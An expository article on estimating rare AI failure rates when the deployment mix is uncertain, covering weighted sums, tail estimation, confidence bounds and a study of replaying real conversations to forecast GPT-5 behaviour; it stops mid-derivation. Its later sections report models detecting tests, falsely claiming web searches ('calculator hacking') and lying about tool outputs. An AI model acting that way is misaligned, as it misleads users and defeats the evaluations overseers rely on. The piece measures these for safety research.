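# Estimating rare AI failure rates when the deployment mix is uncertain

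## Why a total failure rate depends on the mix of use

The failure rate of an AI system is the fraction of its uses that end in a particular kind of failure. When failures are common, a developer can estimate the rate by running the system a few thousand times on typical inputs and counting the failures. This is harder for catastrophic failures, such as a chatbot giving a suicidal user a method or an agent wiping a company's records during an unsupervised job. A careful developer's model may fail in these ways so rarely that thousands of test runs turn up no cases, yet be used so much that the failures still happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query means about one harmful output every day.

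Developers tend to sort inputs into groups, such as everyday chat, coding and medical crises, and estimate how often the model fails in each. But anyone deciding whether to release the model wants to know the failure rate for the whole deployment. That rate depends on both the failure rate in each group and the group's share of real traffic, which developers know only roughly and which changes after release.

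### Categories, shares and the weighted sum

Statisticians call each such group a stratum; a plainer word is category. Categories do not overlap, and every input belongs to exactly one of them. Category k has a share (or weight), w_k, which is the fraction of real use that falls in it. It also has a category failure rate, θ_k, which is the probability that a random input from the category produces the failure in question. The full list of shares, which adds up to 1, is the deployment mix. With K categories, the total failure rate T is

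T = w_1θ_1 + w_2θ_2 + … + w_Kθ_K = Σ w_k θ_k

A random use falls in category k with probability w_k and then fails with probability θ_k. Because the categories do not overlap, the total failure rate is the sum of the products w_k θ_k. This formula is exact, so the only difficulty is knowing the values of w_k and θ_k.

Reliability engineers have worked with this idea for decades and call the deployment mix the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They stress that the same software can be reliable under one pattern of use and unreliable under another. They also point out that a benchmark score has an implicit mix, given by the proportions that happen to be in the dataset.

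The effect is easy to see with failures common enough to count. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested models on reading a chemical's page in a European regulator's database and listing its hazard statements. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on chemicals with a single hazard statement, and 30 mistakes in 70 runs on chemicals with two or more. The study assumed that 80% of requests concern chemicals with several statements, which puts the model's observed total at about 34%. Swap the two shares and the total drops to about 9%, with the same model and the same test results. (The runs covered only nine chemicals, so neither figure is worth much as an estimate. The gap between them is just arithmetic.)

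### A worked example with four categories

The mix can matter far more when failures are rare. For example, suppose an imaginary assistant has four categories of use. The last is long agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps, running commands and editing files, with nobody checking as it goes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Category | Share (w_k) | Category failure rate (θ_k) | Failures per billion uses | Part of total (rounded) |
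|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.9 | 10⁻⁸ | 9 | 7% |
| Coding | 0.0989 | 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 | 8% |
| Medical crises | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 8% |
| Long unsupervised agent tasks | 0.0001 | 10⁻³ | 100 | 78% |
| All uses | 1 | T = 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ | about 129 | |

The total failure rate is 1.29 × 10⁻⁷, or about 129 failures per billion uses. Agent tasks make up 0.01% of uses but account for 78% of the failures, while everyday chat makes up 90% of uses and accounts for 7%.

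Suppose one percentage point of the traffic that the developer counted as chat is really coding. Those uses fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁸, so the total failure rate rises by 0.01 × (10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸) = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is a negligible increase of 0.7%.

Suppose instead that one hundredth of a percentage point moves from chat to agent tasks. The total failure rate rises by 0.0001 × (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁸), or almost exactly 10⁻⁷, to 2.29 × 10⁻⁷, which is a 78% increase. This error in the mix is a hundred times smaller than the chat-to-coding error, but its effect is about 110 times larger, because the effect equals the share that moves multiplied by the gap between the two failure rates.

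For this assistant, even a traffic estimate accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point would be close to useless. It could not distinguish an agent-task share of 0.0001 from one of 0.0011, and the total failure rate would be nearly nine times higher at 0.0011.

### Where the category failure rates come from

The category failure rates used so far have to be estimated, and nobody can measure a rate as low as one in 100 million by counting failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on when to stop testing an AI system, uses a margin of error of z√(p/n), where p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of random test cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the true rate is one in two million and the developer wants to show that it is below one in a million. The margin can then be no larger than the difference between those rates, which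 is also one in two million, so the developer needs about 7.7 million test cases.

A random sample of real use also includes very few of the tasks most likely to fail. A million random uses of the imaginary assistant would include about 100 agent tasks, and the expected number of failures across all four categories would be 0.13, so the developer would have an 88% chance of seeing none. By running 10,000 agent tasks instead, the developer could expect about ten failures in that category, enough for a rough estimate with a hundredth of the runs. This is the main reason to estimate catastrophic failure rates category by category. Because the test runs no longer match the proportions of real use, the developer then has to weight each category's failure rate by its share of real use and add the results.

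Concentrating the runs does not help with chat, where 10,000 runs would produce 0.0001 expected failures. To estimate rates that low, testers extrapolate. Instead of recording only whether each run failed, they score how bad the output was, or how close the model came to producing a harmful one. A failure is then a score above some very high level, and the probability of such a score is called an exceedance probability. Testers can estimate this probability by fitting a curve to the highest scores in the sample and extending it past the top score. The result is called a tail estimate.

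The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values. Averages of many observations tend towards a bell curve, and something similar holds for extremes. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain, scores above a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, under weak conditions that most well-known distributions satisfy. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, give the resulting estimate for a score X, which written out in full is

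P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The tester has n scores, of which N lie above the threshold u, and wants the probability of a score above a higher level x. The scale σ measures how spread out the scores above the threshold are, and the tail shape ξ measures how slowly the probability falls as x rises. At ξ = 0 the probability is proportional to e^(−(x − u)/σ), so every further step of length σ divides it by about 2.7. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Each step then divides the probability by less than the step before, and scores far beyond anything in the sample remain a real possibility. When ξ is negative, scores have a ceiling.

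A small change in ξ greatly changes the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of scores lie above the threshold, σ is one point, and catastrophe begins ten points above the threshold. With ξ = 0, the chance of catastrophe is about 4.5 in ten million. With ξ = 0.2, it is about 4 in a hundred thousand, some ninety times higher. With ξ = −0.1, the ceiling on scores is exactly ten points above the threshold, so the chance of catastrophe is zero.

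This matters more because ξ is hard to estimate. Süveges and Davison warn that uncertainty about it generally leads to "alarmingly wide" confidence intervals. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two language models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold from each. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which gave only 100 such scores per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The scoring scale also caused problems. Toxicity scores that run from 0 to 1 gave values of ξ around 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail. After Zhou stretched the scale to remove its upper limit and looked further into the tail, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative.

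Extrapolation has nevertheless worked tolerably in at least one large trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query produces a harmful response. They transformed those probabilities into scores, fitted a straight line to the ten highest on a logarithmic plot, and extended it. This amounts to assuming ξ = 0 instead of estimating it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but such a wide margin suggests that the category failure rates in a weighted sum are likely to be rough, however well the shares are known.

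Even the probability of failure on a single query can take many samples to measure. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Their method instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and then corrects for the difference in how likely the two versions are to give each answer. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

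Research on extreme weather gives another reason to fit the tails separately. Several types of storm produce heavy rain, and *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) warns that one curve for all of them can misjudge the rarest events if those come mostly from one type while other types supply many of the less extreme readings. A separate curve for each type fits better, but the forecaster then needs to know how often each type occurs. Similarly, a single curve for all chat, code and agent tasks could miss the category that produces most of the rarest failures, but with separate curves the developer needs to know each category's share of use.

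### The constant-rate assumption

Both changes to the mix in the worked example altered the categories' shares but kept each category's failure rate fixed. Anyone who reweights test results from one mix to another assumes that these rates stay fixed, which is easy to overlook. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states the assumption formally for two groups: the distribution of cases and outcomes inside each group is the same in the old and new populations, and only the group proportions may differ. Under that condition, the risk in the new population is a weighted sum of the old group risks.

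Reweighting old results by category requires each category's failure rate to stay the same, which is a strong condition. Suppose the share of agent tasks doubles because a new kind of customer arrives with harder tasks, which fail at a rate of 3 × 10⁻³. The failure rate for agent tasks then rises from 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻³. Reweighting the old results would give 229 failures per billion uses, but the true figure would be 429. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but they note that this could fail in practice because adversaries adapt their queries to the model and ordinary users take it into new settings as it becomes more capable.

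The best evidence on how often such assumptions hold comes from outside AI. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for differences in the participants' age, gender, education, income and politics. The true results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. Results differed between sites even among people with the same recorded traits, although the laboratories tried to follow identical procedures. On a suitably standardised scale, this remaining difference was often smaller than the difference in recorded traits, and so to some degree predictable from it. These were experiments on people, and the pattern may not carry over to AI failures. If it does, a developer who sees the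 mix change a lot should suspect that the category failure rates have changed too.

Finer categories make the assumption safer. A developer could split agent tasks by difficulty, or by what the agent has permission to change, so that the inputs in each category are more alike. But each split leaves smaller shares to measure, and accuracy already mattered most for the share of agent tasks.

### Five ways to handle an uncertain mix

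The most direct approach is to estimate each category's share of use and put the shares into the weighted sum. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* shows how to do this even with old test cases collected in other proportions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead replay recorded conversations through the new model, so the test has the same mix as the recorded traffic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the shares a probability distribution, so the total reflects uncertainty about use. An analyst who does not trust any single distribution can bound the total over every mix that seems plausible. If every mix is plausible, the bound is the failure rate of the worst category, the kind of quantity that *ProME* (2026) tries to keep low when training a model. Finally, a developer can plan the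 testing so that the mix matters less, as *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) proposes for ordinary software whose operational profile is unknown before release.

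## The case for weighting by the best estimate of traffic

Weighting can correct a test whose proportions do not match real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. Either tester could get this figure without new tests by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the shares of cats and dogs in the country.

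A developer should therefore state the best available estimate of the mix rather than default to the proportions of a test set. The same paper adds that any approximation of the real population is better than none, but that is too strong, because a bad approximation can be worse. Counting cats and dogs equally gives 90%, much closer to the truth than the 86% that a bad estimate of nine dogs per cat would give. It is safer to claim that other people can check and correct a mix the developer has written down.

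### The estimator and its variance

Survey statisticians call the method poststratification. Valliant, in *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*, describes the usual procedure: draw a sample, sort its members into categories whose sizes a census has already established, and make an estimate for each category. For an AI system, suppose the developer runs n_k tests in category k and sees x_k failures. The estimated category failure rate is θ̂_k = x_k/n_k, and the estimated total failure rate is

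T̂ = Σ w_k θ̂_k

If the shares are exactly right and the test runs are independent, the variance of this estimate is

Var(T̂) = Σ w_k² Var(θ̂_k)

For rare failures, Var(θ̂_k) is close to θ_k/n_k. If 10,000 of the imaginary assistant's agent tasks produce the expected ten failures, the variance of their estimated failure rate is about 10⁻⁷. With a share of 10⁻⁴, agent tasks add (10⁻⁴)² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁵ to the variance of the total. The corresponding standard error is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a third of the 10⁻⁷ that agent tasks contribute to the total.

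Poststratification weights the data after they are collected. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) treats ordinary stratified sampling, where the statistician fixes the number of observations per category in advance, as a special case. A developer can therefore use the same formula for 10,000 planned agent runs or for old test results sorted into categories.

A published *Comment* (2007) on Gelman's paper points out that the estimator works well in large samples but breaks down when some categories have few observations, and fails completely when a category makes up part of the population but has no observations. Gelman's remedy is a regression model that uses data from similar categories to help estimate the sparse ones.

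A second model usually decides whether an AI's output counts as a failure, and this judge makes mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same weighted sum for a language model's overall failure rate. It estimates the judge's error rates separately in each category, because a judge that is reliable on easy cases may be unreliable on hard ones.

### Age-standardised death rates

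Epidemiologists have used the same sum since the nineteenth century. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to an argument in London in the winter of 1843–44. Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of districts by their average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts have the same mix of ages, and recalculated each district's average as if its population had London's mix. William Ogle made the method routine in England's official mortality statistics in 1883, using the 1881 census as the standard.

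The method is now called direct standardisation. The statistician multiplies the death rate for each age group in the district under study by that group's share of a standard population, then adds up the products. T̂ is the same calculation with tasks in place of age groups and failures in place of deaths.

The choice of categories can reverse a conclusion, as in an example from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard that Keiding and Clayton retell. Westergaard studied a group of Danish doctors, 341 of whom died between 1815 and 1870. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, 301 deaths would have been expected, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors were more likely to live in towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard also split the men by district, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than average. He advised dividing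 the data until further division no longer changed the answer. A developer who sorts tests by topic but not by, say, whether the model can run commands could make the same mistake.

Unlike a deployment mix, a standard population is a convention. Its shares are exact because the statistician chose them, and the result is only for comparing places or years. The manual for the statistics program StatsDirect says in *Direct Standardization* that the size of a standardised rate "has no intrinsic value". A developer who wants to know how many people a model will harm cares about the size of the rate, and has to estimate the shares.

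### A confidence bound when failures are rare

A standard error is of little use when most categories have no observed failures, because the estimated variance for each of those categories is zero, as though the developer knew its failure rate perfectly. The developer needs an upper confidence bound, which is a limit calculated so that it would fall below the true failure rate in at most a stated fraction of repetitions, such as 5%.

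Cancer statisticians had this problem with rare cancers in small populations. The standard solution comes from *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997). Let r_k = w_k/n_k, where w_k is category k's share of traffic and n_k is the number of tests in it. One more failure in category k would raise the estimated total by r_k. If x_k is the number of failures in category k, the estimated total is Σ r_k x_k and its estimated variance is v = Σ r_k² x_k.

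For a single count, the exact confidence limits come from the gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers. No exact limits are known for a weighted sum of counts, so Fay and Feuer approximate them using a gamma distribution with matching mean and variance. For the upper limit, they also add one hypothetical failure in the category where it would raise the estimate most. If R is the largest of the r_k, the upper limit is a high percentile of the gamma distribution with mean T̂ + R and variance v + R². A developer who wants a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time takes the 95th percentile.

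Their most striking example is the rate of Down's syndrome among fifth or later children born in Michigan between 1950 and 1964, adjusted for the mother's age. The data included 740 cases, but one more among the children of mothers under 20 would have raised the adjusted rate from 75.5 per 100,000 to about 110. Mothers under 20 had only 327 of the births in the data, with no cases, but they had 11% of the births in the standard population, which was all births in the state.

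Two competing methods gave upper limits of about 84, while the Fay–Feuer method gave 188. In a simulation based on these data, the competing limits fell below the true rate in 16% and 20% of repetitions, compared with a target of 2.5%. The Fay–Feuer limit never fell below the true rate, so it was probably higher than necessary.

The imaginary assistant has the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests in each of the four categories and finds ten failures among the agent tasks and none elsewhere. The estimated total is 10⁻⁷, close to the true 1.29 × 10⁻⁷. But everyday chat makes up 90% of use, so one failure there would have added 0.9/10,000 = 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. With R at that value, the 95% confidence bound is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2,100 times the true total.

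Almost all of this bound comes from chat, even though the estimate depends almost entirely on agent tasks. Ten thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, and chat is nearly all of the traffic. Reducing chat's part of the bound to 10⁻⁷ would take about 27 million chat runs without a failure. The developer can replace the chat count with a tail estimate, but then the bound relies on the fitted curve, and the Fay–Feuer method no longer applies, because it is for counts.

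Statisticians at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still call the method the gold standard. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, note that nobody has proved that its limits are always safe, although they have been in every simulation so far. Three narrower alternatives sometimes failed on sparse county data, when the local mix of ages was very different from the standard one. Tests that concentrate on dangerous categories also have a very different mix from real traffic, so the older, wider interval seems the right choice for them. At the time, the agency suppressed or flagged rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. Under that rule, a total based on ten agent failures would be either withheld or published with a warning.

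### Refusal rates weighted by prevalence

Few AI safety benchmarks compute a weighted total. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of outputs that passed or failed. Nearly all acknowledged some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. The paper recommends calling such a proportion an observed rate and using "probability" only for figures that have been adjusted to real use.

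Their own adjustment is simple. They take a model's refusal rate in a category of harmful requests and compute

(1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, as an illustration only. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies. The prevalence is the category's share of real queries in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot exchanges, whose users may not be typical. The last two columns follow from the first two.

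| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Refusal rate | Expected non-refusals per 100,000 queries | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 6.9 | 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.806 | 1,150 | 90% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.848 | 120 | 9% |

(These refusal rates are from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text has the values for sexual content and violence the wrong way round, which makes violence look like the bigger source of failures.)

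The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are close, but the expected number of failures is almost ten times higher for sexual content because people ask for it far more often. Yu and colleagues say that converting refusal rates to expected failures changes the picture of risk while preserving the ranking of models. The ranking is preserved within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share, but the mix of categories can change which model looks safer in total. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses slightly more often than Meta's Llama 3 8B, 85% against 83%. Weighted by the WildChat shares, Opus would fail to refuse about 2,000 times per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370 times, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests.

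The numbers are still far from a rate of harm. The formula counts ambiguous answers as failures, although AIR 2024 gives them a middle score. Language models wrote most of the benchmark's prompts, and real people's requests in the same category may be easier or harder to refuse, so the estimate depends heavily on the constant-rate assumption. The formula also counts a failure on self-harm the same as a failure on sexual content, although a failure on self-harm may lead to a death. For catastrophic failures, the developer would have to define the failure narrowly enough that adding up the counts makes sense.

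Yu and colleagues also tried a version that includes severity, using newer models and simulated conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated monthly burden was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because the calculation attributes 59% of the teenagers' use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The researchers took the frequency of each problem from a national health survey of teenagers. The survey is a reasonable substitute when traffic data are missing, but the number of teenagers with a problem may be a poor guide to the number of conversations about it.

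### What equal weights assume

A test that reports failures per 100,000 queries may look as though it has already dealt with the mix. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took five harmful prompts from each of 18 AIR 2024 categories, such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations, and sampled 100 answers to each from every model. The repetition was worthwhile. Two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, had almost the same score on a conventional benchmark run, but failure rates of 19.5% and 7.8% over the 9,000 answers from each. (Failures here include gibberish and answers that hedge without clearly refusing.)

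Broadwater then multiplies these rates by query volume, which gives 19,504 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS. These figures hold only if every query is one of these harmful requests and the 18 categories are equally common. If only 7% of queries were harmful, roughly the sum of the four WildChat shares above, and the rest never produced such failures, Gemma's figure would be about 1,350. Broadwater says that the results are conditional on the operational profile tested, but does not state that profile in the calculation.

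Equal weights are a sensible default for comparing models when nobody knows the traffic, but they can consistently overstate reliability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that people run into a model's weak areas in proportion to how much of the task space those areas cover, so a benchmark that counts each area once gives too little weight to the wide ones. In the paper's simplest model, where the gaps in a system's knowledge vary randomly in size, such a benchmark is twice as optimistic about average reliability as it should be. The paper's preferred correction is to reweight each domain by its share in usage logs.

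Poststratification does not guarantee a realistic mix, because the tester can weight towards any target. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), researchers rewrote benchmark questions in different styles and lost some, especially hard ones. They used poststratification to restore the original balance of easy and hard questions. This was the right correction for comparing styles, but the target was still the benchmark's mix.

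### Reweighting tests that already exist

Developers often have thousands of old test results, collected in proportions that suited debugging. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes reusing them. The engineer models the conditions in which the system will operate, giving each class of situation a probability, and then assigns every old test case to one of those classes. The engineer weights each result by its class's modelled probability divided by that class's share of the tests.

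For the tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs, each dog would count 0.429/0.1 ≈ 4.3 times and each cat 0.571/0.9 ≈ 0.63 times, and the weighted accuracy would be 90.7%. With so few dogs, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the 1,000 pictures had matched the population. The paper therefore warns that significance levels need recalculating. It also requires at least some test data in every class that occurs with non-negligible probability, because weighting can't correct for untested situations.

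The paper's main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains, where there are too many combinations of weather, track and signals to write down a probability for each. Engineers instead specify how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm works out the probabilities of the combinations. They can build such a model before release, when there are no traffic logs yet. A chatbot's users are much harder to describe this way than a railway line, and the modelled shares for them might be little more than guesses.

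### Errors in the shares

The obvious objection is that a single total doesn't show the error in the shares. The variance formula and the Fay–Feuer interval both treat the shares as known, as in a census or a standard population, so they leave out any error in the traffic estimate. If the imaginary assistant's agent-task share is 0.0011 but is estimated as 0.0001, the total is too low by about 10⁻⁶. That is about 30 times the standard error of 3 × 10⁻⁸ from 10,000 agent runs.

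Defenders of the method answer that the shares are published and anyone can replace them. Yu and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and encourage practitioners to substitute their own. Replacing a share takes no new test runs, only multiplication and addition. A company can also measure its own mix, as the one in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) did by having a language model classify its internal requests. When the company repeated this for a different period, no category's share had changed by more than three percentage points. This check is reassuring for common tasks, but a category with a share of 0.0001 could grow a hundredfold and still pass it.

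The reply is good, but it works only if the developer publishes the failure rate for each category as well as the total. That is worth doing anyway, because an average can hide a high failure rate in one group. In the train paper's example, a detector could miss one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and still meet an average target of about one in 100 million if the two groups were equally common.

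The reply also requires someone to have a better estimate of the traffic share. When Yu and colleagues estimated a chatbot operator's annual liability for copyright violations, they needed the fraction of queries that tried to get around the model's safeguards to obtain copyrighted material. No reliable figure existed, so they used the fraction of all queries that looked like attempts to get around safeguards on any subject, about 1%. They acknowledge that this is probably too high, because many of those attempts have nothing to do with copyright, but that it may be too low, because people also ask for copyrighted text directly.

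## The case for replaying real conversations instead of weighting categories

A developer with a traffic log (a sample of recorded real conversations or tasks) can estimate the total failure rate without choosing what share of traffic to assign to each category. The developer draws conversations from the log at random, has the new model answer them and counts the failures. If 1% of users ask for copyrighted text, about 1% of the sample will be such requests, even if nobody has thought of copyright as a category.

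OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on the company's GPT-5 series and compared its forecasts with what the models did after release.

### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while GPT-5.2 is still in use. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, they delete everything after that message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

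An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any they care about to their list. For each kind on the list, they write fixed instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The fraction of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the fraction it flags with the forecast.

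Because the conversations are a random sample of the log, the expected fraction of failures is the weighted sum Σ w_k θ_k, where each weight w_k is category k's share of the log. The sum is the same however one divides the inputs into categories, and nobody has to calculate it, so Westergaard's problem of where to stop dividing does not arise.

Replay should also give better estimates of each category's failure rate, because it uses messages people really sent, whereas Yu and colleagues measured refusal rates mostly on machine-written prompts.

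Models can also often tell when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, conventional tests give failure rates that are too low, and no choice of category weights can correct them.

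The simulated conversations did not match the real ones perfectly. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post attributed the gap to tool errors and similar surprises, which can prompt a model to reason that it may be in a test.

### Forecasts and results for the GPT-5 series

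Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The logs left out some traffic, including business accounts. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned, each with its own failure rate across all the traffic. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

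They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a line relating earlier models' test results to their real rates, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rates from its test results. This method covers only nine kinds of disallowed content.

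Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviours are much more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that roughly identifies the common ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

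Predicting the direction of a change is a harder test. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). However, three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero, so the method predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation is probably better, but the sample is small.

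The main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict the new model's misbehaviour rates better than the previous model's rates did, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues note that it was closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. They consider this comparison more important because large changes matter most for a release decision. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed, and nobody knows before the release which cases those will be.

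The result is also almost irrelevant to rare failures, because the scoring rule judges a forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count, so common misbehaviours dominate the average. The real rate of fabricated facts was 322 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 127 and the previous model's rate was 268. The real rate of lying about tools was 207 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 198 and the previous model's rate was 65. The simulation's loss on the first nearly cancelled its gain on the second. Extremism, with a real rate of 4.6 per 100,000, moved the score about a seventieth as much as either.

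The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

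The study shows that replay can produce usable forecasts of fairly common failures. It does not show that replay does this better than careful weighting, because neither method that replay was compared with was a weighted sum of category failure rates.

### Preregistration and later corrections

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, publicly recording their predictions and statistical tests so that they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, without changing the hypotheses or tests. They first looked at the results on 21 April.

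They then found two mistakes. An error in their code had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a worse guide. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The June version of the paper by Williams and colleagues gives the results at each stage:

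| Stage | Simulation better than previous rates | p | Simulation better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from the average scores, not the counts of wins. The last one is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it does not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

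The April forecasts were still blind, which is the main protection against fitting them to the answer. But they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-5.4. Only the March forecasts were available then, and they beat neither rival by a statistically significant margin.

### Changed conversations and an unrealistic test environment

A replay can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 also replay conversations from its own deployment, once those existed. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its misbehaviour rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it replays its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate after release. Then

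r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

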